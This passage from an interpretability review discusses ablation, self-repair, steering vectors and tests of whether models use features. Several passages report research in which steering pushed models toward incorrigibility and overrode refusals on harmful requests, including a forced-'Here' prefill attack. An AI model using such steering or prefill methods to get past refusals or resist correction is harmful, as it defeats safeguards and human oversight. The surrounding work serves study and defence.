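Backups and erasers affect a bidirectional test differently. Suppose component A adds 2 logits. A backup adds nothing while A is working and 1.4 logits when A is missing. An eraser subtracts 1.4 logits while A is working and nothing when A is missing. The table shows how the output logit changes in each case.

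| Experiment | With a backup | With an eraser |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Ablate A and hold the later component at its normal output | −2 | −2 |
| Ablate only the later component | 0 | +1.4 |
| Ablate both | −2 | −0.6 |
| Install A's output on a prompt where both are silent | +2 | +0.6 |

Only the backup makes induction and suppression give different results. It reduces the suppression result to 0.6 but leaves the induction result at 2, because the backup has nothing to add when the prompt lacks the relevant information. An eraser reduces both results to 0.6, which is A's net contribution to the output.

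Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads on ordinary text. They found it in several model families, but the amount varied widely between heads and between tokens. On some tokens the compensation exceeded what the head had contributed, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Some of the repair came from a normalization step, in which the model divides the residual vector by a number proportional to its length before producing logits. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so this step magnifies whatever is left. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, it made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Because the total repair varies so much, a researcher can't recover a component's true importance by dividing a small ablation effect by a fixed number.

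Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components behind self-repair are already responding to the signal before anyone ablates anything. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to values between the one for a true statement and the one for its false counterpart. They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. On their scale, a dose λ of +1 is the core's natural value, −1 is its value on the counterpart, and 0 is the midpoint. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

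contribution = own + γλ

Of the 81 slopes γ, 68 reliably differed from zero, and 52 of those were negative, meaning the component contributed more as the core's signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model), whereas a backup that switches on only after the signal has gone would have produced a bend. However, a gentle curve is still possible with five doses. Ahmad and colleagues also considered only components whose weights involve words for truth or falsehood, so the share with negative slopes may not be typical.

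If later components offset a signal in proportion to its strength, they reduce the effects of weakening and strengthening it by the same fraction. This kind of self-repair makes a feature look weak in both tests, so it can't explain why the feature passes one and fails the other.

### Testing for a backup

The best-documented backups are in the GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences such as the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. Three attention heads, called name movers, write the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three lowers the margin between the correct and incorrect names by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

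A dormant backup is hard to find because it can look exactly like an irrelevant component while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate's effect twice:

growth = effect of ablating it with the main heads removed − effect of ablating it with them present

An irrelevant head has little effect whether or not the name movers are present, while a backup has an effect only when they are gone. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed separated the eight known backups from the rest with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. To check whether any similar damage would activate the backups, Gong and colleagues also removed 16 other sets of three heads, which did about as much harm as removing the name movers. The AUC fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically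 to the loss of the name movers.

In a similar test, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had identified for animacy, the distinction between living and nonliving things, and reran the search on what was left. It found almost nothing in any of four models. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components, but it probably would not have missed a compact one.

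Another test holds later components at their normal outputs during the ablation, so they can't compensate. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six Pythia models trained on the same data. In each model, they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the correct name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. Then they repeated the ablation while holding the backup heads fixed, along with the copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. The table gives the results in logits for four of the models.

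| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the margin | Fall with both groups held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models, the margin rose slightly after the ablation, so a researcher using only ablation would have concluded that the retrieval heads were useless or mildly harmful. Holding the other heads fixed revealed nearly the whole loss. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, however, the margin fell by twice the contribution removed. Holding a component fixed also blocks its effects on everything after it, so the method can overstate a component's importance.

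Self-repair offset less of the damage in the larger models. If this also holds for text other than template sentences and for models with more than 12 billion parameters, redundancy is a less plausible explanation for a failed ablation in today's much larger models than the early work on GPT-2 suggests.

### Features that need partners

A feature that produces a behavior only in combination with others, like an input to the AND gates that Chen and colleagues describe, can pass the suppression test but fail the induction test because the other features are inactive. Steering experiments are especially prone to this problem because they often add a feature to prompts unlike those on which it is normally active. For example, raising the unknown-entity latent during a request for a limerick may do nothing simply because the model has no fact to recall.

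*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) ablated sets of attention heads to imitate language impairments, and scored the models on 15 test items. Across 54 sets, the median score was 8.5 for the intact models and 4 with the heads ablated. Restoring all the heads brought the score back to 8, but restoring only the most helpful head brought it to 5.5. That figure overstates the effect of a typical head, because it uses the best result from up to eight heads tested per set. Restoring heads one at a time would therefore have shown little effect, even though the set as a whole accounted for most of the damage.

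To separate a joint requirement from irrelevance, the experimenter installs the suspected partners as well and calculates

interaction = effect of A and B together − effect of A alone − effect of B alone

Suppose installing A raises the rate of a behavior by 2 percentage points, installing B raises it by 3, and installing both raises it by 60. The interaction is 55 points, so A matters even though installing it alone had little effect. If A were irrelevant, installing both would raise the rate by about 3 points. A simpler version of the test installs A in a closely matched prompt, where the other factors it needs are probably already present.

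Even when the interaction is large, A may be either permissive, like gasoline in Anderson and Sternberg's car, or instructive, like the accelerator. The experimenter can find out which by keeping A's partners in place and varying A over its natural range. If the behavior appears once A passes a low threshold and then stays constant as A increases further, A is permissive. In that case, the failed induction test was good reason to doubt that A makes the model produce the behavior, and it is more accurate to say that the behavior requires A.

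### Floors and ceilings

Because the baseline rate limits how far a behavior can rise or fall, an edit may have equal and opposite effects on the model's logits but very unequal effects on the measured rate. For a choice between two answers, the probability p of the first depends on the logit difference m:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

If m is 4, the model picks the first answer 98.2% of the time. Adding 2 logits raises this to 99.8%, and subtracting 2 lowers it to 88.1%, so the increase is 1.6 percentage points and the decrease is 10.1. From a baseline of 50%, either change would have shifted the rate by 38.1 points.

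The smaller change is also easy to miss. With 100 independent replies in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points for the increase and 3.5 for the decrease. The decrease would be nearly three standard errors, but the increase would be only about one, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters along a direction for corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct or change an AI system. Steering had a strong effect toward incorrigibility and a smaller one toward corrigibility. They attribute this to the models already being highly corrigible without steering, especially the two larger ones, and used incorrigibility as the target in the rest of their experiments.

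Their explanation is plausible, but the compression of percentages near their upper limit may not fully account for the result. The study's standard score is the difference in logits between the two answers, which has no upper limit. If a steering vector moves that score less in one direction than in the other, the limit must be inside the model. Later layers might, for example, respond less to further increases in a feature that is already strong. A direct check would be to steer toward corrigibility on prompts that make the models less corrigible, such as an instruction to resist changes. If the effect was small only because the models were already so corrigible, it should now be large. If it stayed small, the direction would be better at producing incorrigible answers than at representing corrigibility.

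Researchers can detect the simplest ceiling effects by reporting logits as well as rates, or by choosing prompts with a baseline rate near 50%. For long replies, no single logit difference captures the behavior, so the choice of prompts matters more.

Steering strength can also limit how far a behavior can be induced. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, from speaking like a pirate to manipulating the user, with coefficients from 1 to 20. The target trait usually became stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient, and then weakened as the replies lost coherence. A failure to induce a behavior at one large coefficient may therefore mean only that the coefficient was too large.

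### Removal that leaves the feature in place

An ablation can also fail because the feature survives it. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) discusses two ways this can happen to sparse autoencoder latents. The paper studies how Google's Gemma 3 4B represents the speaker, which may be the default assistant, a persona such as an English teacher or a talking dog, or a character in a story.

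An autoencoder often splits one concept among several latents. Danilov and colleagues estimate, from measurements on other autoencoders, that each concept is split among two or three. If there are 2.5 latents per concept and they split the inputs evenly, without overlap, then ablating one leaves the concept untouched on about 60% of the inputs. The model may also hold the same information at several tokens, so if an experimenter removes it from one, the model can still use the copies at the others when it processes later tokens.

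Later layers can also restore a removed feature. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction, partly replacing what was missing. They warn that this replacement may come from some other kind of self-repair.

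For a small push along certain directions, they approximate the response of the next layer by a number e, so that

push remaining after the next layer = (1 + e) × original push

With e = −1 nothing remains of the push, and with e = 0.5 it grows by half. In layers that showed the correction, the strongest parts of the previous layer's output clustered around these two values. Small edits of either sign have little effect along a direction with e near −1. But the correction starts to weaken once an experimenter more than doubles the previous layer's contribution. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering often needs very large coefficients. An ablation can't be enlarged in this way, because it can remove only as much of a feature as is there. A feature along such a direction should therefore induce the behavior at high strength but have no effect when removed.

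When adding a feature changes a model's behavior but ablating it does not, there are two possible interpretations. If a later layer restores the feature, the ablation did not test how the model behaves without it. But if the next layer would have erased the feature anyway, later layers were not relying on it, and the ablation's null result is correct.

The experimenter can tell these apart by measuring the feature's strength along v at later layers and tokens after the edit. Suppose the strength is 4 in a normal run, and after the experimenter removes the feature at layer 10, its strength returns to 3 by layer 16. Components from layer 16 onward then still receive three quarters of the usual signal, so the behavior's survival is weak evidence about whether they need it. The next step is to remove the direction at every layer and token, or to ablate the whole family of related latents. If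 the strength at layer 16 is close to zero both with and without the edit, the feature fades by that layer on its own.

### Absence and its opposite

Danilov and colleagues conclude that researchers should steer in both directions instead of ablating. They argue that adding a latent's decoder direction works even if other latents carry the same concept, and that a negative coefficient shows what is at the other end of the axis. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed a behavior they knew was connected to it. They therefore steered on every token, using each latent at plus and minus twice its highest activation in their data.

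Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss a latent because one ablation failed, but a weaker reason to replace ablation with subtraction. If a latent can produce a behavior under strong steering but the model doesn't normally use it, ablating it would also leave the behavior unchanged, so the preliminary check fits either explanation. Ablating the related latents together at every token would address the problem of split concepts and still test removal.

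Subtracting a latent's direction tests something different from adding it, because a latent's activation can't fall below zero. If the activation is 40% of its maximum and the experimenter subtracts twice the maximum, the result corresponds to −160%, a value the autoencoder would never assign. As with latent 10 in GPT-4o, the subtraction also changes the model's activations on tokens where the latent is inactive. Latent 4360, one of those that Danilov and colleagues link to speaking in character, is active on only 1 to 3% of tokens, so nearly all of the negative steering with it was applied to tokens where there was nothing to remove.

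Pushing a model away from one concept can bring in another. Danilov and colleagues identified 92 latents that make Gemma's writing more vivid and literary. Subtracting 11 of them made the prose plainer, but it also made the model comment on the story as an assistant or give its characters an assistant's mannerisms. Subtracting 4 of 15 latents that bring out the assistant made the writing more literary. A researcher who counted only literary language would have recorded the 11 results as just a loss of literary style.

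These results don't show whether the subtraction added the assistant or only removed what was suppressing it. Nine of the 11 latents were almost inactive when the model spoke as the default assistant, so their absence alone might be enough to restore the assistant. Setting them to exactly zero on persona prompts would distinguish the two explanations. If the assistant appears at zero, the persona depends on those latents, but if it appears only below zero, the subtraction has pushed the model toward something new.

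Strong steering can change a model's behavior consistently even when the direction is random. Danilov and colleagues tried 50 random directions in each of three layers and applied the same consistency test they had used for the latents. Between 40% and 72% of the random directions passed, but none produced assistant-like behavior and very few made the text more literary. So at these strengths, a consistent change is weak evidence that a latent matters, and the kind of change is much better evidence.

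### Inputs on which the effect reverses

An edit can have opposite effects on different inputs, and sometimes the edit itself is to blame. Ahmad and colleagues show that setting a neuron to a fixed value v amounts to choosing a different dose for every pair of statements:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the average of the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the counterpart minus its value on the statement being tested. Suppose a core neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, so m is 4. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2, which takes the neuron past its value for the false statement. On the false statement, the same edit gives 2 × 4 / 4 = +2, twice the natural signal. These opposite effects could nearly cancel in an average over both statements, even though the verdict depends heavily on the neuron.

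Mean ablation avoids the problem for this pair, because a mean of 4 gives a dose of zero. But for a pair with values of 4.5 and 4.3, the same mean gives a dose of −4 on the first statement. Setting the neuron to the midpoint of each pair avoids both errors.

For some concepts, the steering vector produces the reverse of the intended effect. Bas and Novak report that Tan and colleagues found such "anti-steerable" concepts in 2024. Tan and colleagues also found that unintended biases in the data contribute substantially to how individual inputs respond. How well a vector separates its training examples does not seem to predict these problems. Across their own 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation between that separation and steering success (r = −0.045).

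A feature may promote a behavior on normal prompts and oppose it on reversed ones. Induction and suppression can then succeed at different rates if reversed prompts are more common in one set of prompts than in the other. Suppose that normal prompts make up 80 of the 100 in X₀, which lack the behavior, but only 20 of the 100 in X₁, which show it. If each edit works on half of the normal prompts and none of the reversed ones, raising the feature induces the behavior on 40 prompts, but removing it suppresses the behavior on only 10.

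A feature that usually promotes a behavior may suppress it on some prompts, which we can call reversed. Raising the feature on a reversed prompt in X₀ suppresses a behavior that is already absent, and removing it on a reversed prompt in X₁ promotes a behavior that is already present, so the model's behavior doesn't change in either case. The bidirectional standard otherwise favors clean sets of prompts, but such sets hide these reversals. The experimenter can find reversed prompts by looking at the logits for each prompt, or by including prompts on which the model shows the behavior about half the time. An irrelevant feature should produce small, scattered changes, while a feature with reversed prompts should produce large changes of both signs, and the reversals should persist when the experimenter rewords those prompts slightly.

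### When a failure counts against a claim

How much a failed test matters depends on the claim being tested. If a behavior persists after the feature is completely removed, the feature was not necessary for it on those inputs. This is true even if a backup produced the behavior after the removal, but the feature may still have contributed in the normal run. Similarly, a feature that needs a partner is not sufficient on prompts that lack the partner, although it may still be a cause on prompts that have it.

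For the weaker claim, a failed suppression test is serious evidence only if the experimenter has ruled out other explanations. The feature must have been active on the tested inputs and stayed suppressed at later layers and tokens. The logits must have been able to change, and large opposite changes must not have canceled out across prompts. These checks need little more than the measurements from the original experiment. To look for backups, the experimenter needs new runs that ablate candidates jointly or hold later components fixed. For a failed induction test, the experimenter should have tried several strengths, including ones that occur naturally, on matched prompts where the likely partners were present.

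A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the checks are worth. Suppose a researcher thinks a feature is three times as likely to be a real cause as not, and that irrelevant features fail the suppression test 90% of the time. If real causes fail it 40% of the time, because of backups and incomplete removal, a failure lowers the odds from 3 to 1 to

3 × 0.40 / 0.90 ≈ 1.3 to 1

and the feature is still more likely than not to be a cause. If the checks reduce the failure rate of real causes to 5%, the same failure lowers the odds to

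3 × 0.05 / 0.90 ≈ 0.17 to 1

or about 1 to 6 in favor of a real cause. The premise that a used feature will show both effects is therefore false as a general rule, but experimenters can make it nearly true for a particular test. A researcher who blames a failure on redundancy without looking for a backup has not done so, and the failure should still lower confidence in the claim.

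## Whether success in both directions shows that the model uses the feature

A feature can pass the bidirectional standard even if the model normally produces the behavior in some other way. Che and Li checked for this by running induction and suppression tests at values that features take on ordinary inputs. A published latent that steers a model strongly had almost no effect at those values. Two other directions had a large effect in one test and a much smaller effect in the other.

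### Four claims about a feature

Che and Li separate four claims that researchers often run together, and ask for stronger evidence for each than studies usually give.

| Claim | Meaning | Usual evidence | Evidence Che and Li ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature tracks a concept | It separates the examples used to find it | It separates new examples, with the layer, token and labels fixed in advance |
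| Control | Changing the feature changes the behavior | Steering works at one strength | The predicted effect appears at a measured value, which the researcher compares with the natural range |
| Sufficiency | The feature's natural values bring about the behavior | Installation has some effect | The share of the natural difference in behavior that installation reproduces |
| Use | The model's own computation depends on the feature | Removal has some effect | The share that removal eliminates, or the share of an earlier edit's effect that rescue reverses, whichever is larger |

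Claims that a feature is sufficient for a behavior, or that the model uses it, are about the feature's natural range, the values it takes on ordinary inputs without intervention. A researcher can meet the bidirectional standard without testing any value in that range, for example by adding a large multiple of a direction in one experiment and projecting the direction out in another.

To measure these two claims, Che and Li pair each prompt c₁ that should show the behavior with a matched prompt c₀ that should not. For example, c₁ might ask who directed an unknown film and c₀ who directed a famous one. Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's natural values on the two prompts, and let Y(c, z) be the behavior on prompt c when the experimenter sets the feature to z. The natural difference in behavior is

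D = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Installation runs c₀ with the value from c₁, and removal runs c₁ with the value from c₀:

installation = average of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / D

removal = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / D

A result of 1 means that changing this one feature has as much effect as changing the prompt. Rescue starts with an edit U at an earlier layer, which lowers both the feature and the behavior on c₁. The experimenter leaves U in place and restores the feature to Z₁ at a later layer:

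rescue = average of [Y(U and restoration) − Y(U)] / average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(U)]

In Llama 3.1 8B, the feature was the difference between the average activations for unknown and known entities at layer 15. The unedited model declined 120 of 400 questions about known entities and 299 of 400 about unknown ones, a difference of 179. Installing the feature raised the known-entity count from 120 to 280, an installation score of 160/179, or 0.89. Removing it lowered the unknown-entity count only from 299 to 287, a removal score of 12/179, or 0.07. An edit at layer 12 lowered the unknown-entity count from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction at layer 15 raised it to 262, a rescue score of 13/50, or 0.26.

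Che and Li take the larger of removal and rescue as the strength of use, because redundancy can make a removal test miss a feature. This rule is generous because rescue, a kind of denoising, is closer to installation than to removal. A direction that can push the model toward declining may undo part of an earlier edit even if that edit worked mainly through another mechanism. The Llama direction's use strength of 0.26 comes entirely from rescue.

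### Steering beyond the natural range

The published steering raised Gemma 2 2B's rate of declining to answer from 33% to 79%. Che and Li then took 400 other questions about unknown entities and set the unknown-entity latent to chosen values at the last token of each entity's name.

| Latent's value at the entity token | Questions declined | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
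| No edit (median 4.8, maximum 31.7) | 37.0% | |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of ordinary values | 38.5% | +1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches | 49.0% | +12.0 |

Part of the gap between 46 and 1.5 points comes from the number of tokens edited. The published steering changes every token from the entity to the end of the prompt, while these edits change only one. Using the extreme value instead of the natural one on the same token adds 10.5 points.

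Che and Li suggest that such a large edit can act through later computations that the latent's ordinary variation never engages. Their numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the push. Relative to the median, the extreme value pushes the latent by 113 units and the natural value pushes it by about 10.7. Under proportional growth, the natural value would add 12.0 × 10.7/113, or about 1.1 points, close to the 1.5 they measured. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary variation in this latent, at this token, has little influence on whether the model declines, but it doesn't show that strong steering switches on a separate mechanism.

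A weak test could also produce a small effect, so Che and Li ran a positive control. They computed a direction from pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. At one token, they then set the strength along that direction to its average on the refusal prompts. This raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts, so values that occur naturally can have large effects in the same model.

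They also tested the companion latent, which is active on known entities, by changing the name a question used for an entity. Gemma answered more accurately when asked about the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* than about "BFP4F", and across 500 such pairs the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual vector at one token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the known-entity latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The information that helped the model was present at that token, but this latent did not carry it.

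### The same tests on other features

Che and Li also tested two known–unknown directions, one in Llama and one in Gemma, and a set of 147 sparse autoencoder latents for grammatical number. The latents came from Pythia 70M, a very small language model, which had to choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". The table gives each effect as a fraction of the natural difference, except for rescue, which is given as a fraction of the earlier edit's effect.

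| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement latents, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |

The Llama and Gemma directions both pass the bidirectional standard if it requires only a detectable effect each way, since all four 95% intervals for installation and removal exclude zero. But installing the Llama direction can produce nearly all of the behavior, while removing it hardly reduces the behavior. In Gemma, removal has a much larger effect than installation. Reporting only that both tests succeeded would hide this difference between the two directions.

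All four intervals for the two latents include zero. They are also wide, with upper ends from 0.24 to 0.39, because there were only 148 pairs of questions. The data rule out these latents as the main carriers of the difference, but a latent responsible for a fifth of it could easily have produced the same results. Che and Li did not run rescue on either latent, so they treat the effect of removing a latent as a lower limit on how much the model uses it.

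The low removal figure for Llama has at least two possible explanations besides the feature being irrelevant. Later components may have compensated for the edit, or the model may have read the same information from other tokens. The refusal direction in the positive control shows how much the second possibility can matter. Removing it at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. The first edit alone would have suggested that refusals barely depend on the direction, because it left the direction in place everywhere else.

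The agreement latents come closest to a complete success. Changing random sets of latents with similar firing rates moved the outcome far less, by 0.28 to 0.65 logits, compared with a natural difference of 7.32. But this was also the easiest case. Che and Li changed 147 latents together, at the outputs of all six of the model's layers. The last layer's output goes straight to the step that produces the logits, so some of the latents may just record the verb the model has already selected.

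### How the experimenter writes the value

To set a latent to a new value, the experimenter has to change the residual stream itself, and many different changes give the same reading from the autoencoder's encoder. Che and Li compared two procedures, which they call update rules. The decoder update moves the residual vector along each latent's decoder direction d by the desired change in its activation, from a to a*:

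h ← h + sum of (a* − a)d over the chosen latents

This is simple, but if the experimenter reruns the encoder, the readings don't exactly match the requested values. The encoder-constrained update searches for a change to h that makes them match.

| Update rule for the agreement latents | Largest average error in the readings, installation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
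| Encoder-constrained | 0.0000003 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The more accurate procedure reproduced less of the behavior. Later layers read the residual stream, not the encoder's output, so an edit can produce the intended encoder output and still leave out part of what those layers respond to. "We set the latent to its natural value" therefore doesn't fully describe an experiment, and the difference between 0.88 and 0.56 is large enough to change the conclusion.

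The same problem arises when an experimenter uses an autoencoder to edit a plain direction. When Che and Li wrote their known–unknown directions through the decoder, about three quarters of the edit's length was perpendicular to the intended direction. Setting the strength along the direction reduced that share to about 1%, so they used that method for the results above.

### Natural values in an unnatural state

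Copying a value that occurs naturally can still put a model in a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a model's ordinary activations fill a disk of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk, 1.41 from the center, although each coordinate is ordinary on its own.

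Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common methods: patching along a difference of averages, replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping subspaces found by an automated search. Some departures are harmless because the unusual part of the state doesn't affect later layers. Others can activate pathways that ordinary inputs don't, and the output may then seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

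Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already built a three-unit network in which this happens. The network returns its input x unchanged. Unit h₁ copies the input, but the output ignores it. Unit h₂ is always 0, though the output would respond to it if it changed. Unit h₃ copies the input and passes it on:

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the ignored unit with the idle one and leaves out the unit the model uses.

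| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, strength along v copied from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Input 5, strength along v copied from input 1 | 3 | −2 | 5 | 1 |
| Input 5, v projected out | 2.5 | −2.5 | 5 | 0 |

Installation and removal both score exactly 1, and so would rescue. The strength along v also tracks the input perfectly. This direction would satisfy all four of Che and Li's claims, even though on ordinary inputs the signal reaches the output only through h₃. The strength along v correlates with the input because of the ignored unit, and changing it affects the output because of the idle unit, h₂. The only sign of the problem is that h₂ takes the values 2, −2 and −2.5, when it is 0 on every ordinary input. Checking the strength along v would not reveal this, because that strength stays within its natural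 range in both swaps.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. They trained a direction inside an MLP so that patching it would make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the MLP's entire activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, as they do h₁ in the small network, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction trained in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it, and the reduction was still 127.5% after a similar correction.

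Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling this an illusion. They applied the correction to h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the small network. Copying its value from input 5 into input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, but after the correction the output reaches only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject h₃ too. They also noted that patching the MLP direction flipped the model's choice only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

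The first objection is correct, so a drop after the correction does not prove that there is a dormant pathway. The second is less convincing, because several components usually share a task, and Makelov and colleagues had noted that three components with effects of about 50% would be enough to change the answer. Neither objection addresses the result for the whole MLP. Copying its entire activation, a combination of values that the model really computed, had no effect in the intended direction. The MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their results suggest the same pattern in every MLP on such a path. Although the two sides disagree about the word "illusion", both accounts give researchers reason not to claim that the model uses this MLP's output to choose the name.

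Makelov and colleagues consider this problem less likely in the residual stream, which is where Che and Li make their edits. It is still easy to check for the problem by comparing the effect of a part with the effect of the whole. The suspicious pattern is an effect from the part but not from the whole. In the video-game experiment, the whole residual vector had an effect and the latent did not.

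### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steering almost never puts a model in a state that any prompt could produce. A model with a limited context length accepts a finite number of prompts, so ordinary inputs reach only a finite number of points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points almost surely gives a point that no prompt reaches. The proof covers random vectors and differences between average activations. Even a vector designed to force a match at one token will almost surely produce a mismatch at the next.

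This result can't separate good interventions from bad ones, because it applies equally to tiny and enormous pushes. Similar reasoning casts doubt on whether a state can exactly match an ordinary one after almost any partial edit, including installation. The interpretation depends on how far the edited state is from ordinary ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. Their proof also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

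Their experiments, on three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, provide some evidence about how far steered activations are from those a prompt can produce. They searched for a prompt of the same length that would reproduce the steered activations, and found no match even for the first token. Choosing the nearest available token at each position mostly recovered the original prompt, which gave the original, unsteered answer. They also put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the real request. With enough examples the model stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. A long prompt changes many things besides refusal, so distance across the whole activation vector is a crude measure of whether prompting and steering work alike.

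The experiment also shows that a prompt can produce the same behavior through a different state. The theorem concerns states, so it doesn't support the paper's broader claim that no prompt produces steered behavior. Comparing two attacks gives better evidence that steering a model's internal state can control its behavior even when changing the text doesn't. Forcing the reply to begin with "Here" made Llama 3 8B comply with 93% of harmful requests, and steering raised this to 99%. In a version trained to withstand internal attacks, the forced opening never worked, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time.

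### Several directions with the same effect

Even if an edit works through an ordinary pathway, the direction that the researcher found may be one of many that would have worked. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why. For a small push, the change in the model's logits is approximately

change in logits ≈ αJv

where the matrix J describes how strongly each logit responds to each part of the activation. If some other direction v₀ has no effect on the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

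αJ(v + v₀) = αJv

Steering with v + v₀ gives the same output as steering with v, even though the two vectors may point in very different directions. This is exact only for small pushes on one prompt, since J changes from prompt to prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on a Llama and a Qwen model with five traits, such as politeness and formality. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. They then compared difference-of-averages vectors with vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

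These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because two vectors that both failed to change the trait would also receive similar scores. Principal component analysis also doesn't determine a vector's sign, so the method could equally have returned each vector reversed, which by the formula above would have the opposite effect. We would expect similar scores if many of the effects were small. The evidence on refusal is stronger. Che and Li cite two studies, including the one by Joad and colleagues, that found geometrically distinct refusal directions with similar effects on how often a model refuses harmful and harmless requests.

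Removal can distinguish some directions that steering can't. If v and v₀ are at right angles and both have length one, the effects of projecting out v and v + v₀ are approximately

removing v: −(h·v)Jv

removing v + v₀: −½(h·v + h·v₀)Jv

The effect of removing the mixed direction depends on h·v₀, the amount of v₀ in the model's ordinary activations. If h·v is 2 and h·v₀ is 0, removing the mixed direction has half the effect of removing v. This is a reason to test in both directions, but there is an exception. If h·v is 0 and h·v₀ is 4, the model isn't using v, yet removing the mixed direction changes the output as much as removing v does when h·v is 2. Here v corresponds to the idle unit in Makelov and colleagues' network, and v₀ to the ignored one. A dormant pathway is therefore a special case of non-uniqueness, in which adding an ignored direction makes an unused one appear to track the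 concept.

### Passing a signal on

Suppose a direction passes all these checks: swapping its natural values moves the behavior both ways, the edited states look ordinary, and no other direction works as well. The model then uses the direction, but it may do so only to pass information along. In the three-unit network, h₃ passes every reasonable test, but it only holds a copy of the input.

Joshi and colleagues argue that changing how often a model refuses by editing a layer doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer may have computed it, and the edited layer may only hold the result. This problem is especially common in the residual stream, because it carries information from one layer to the next.

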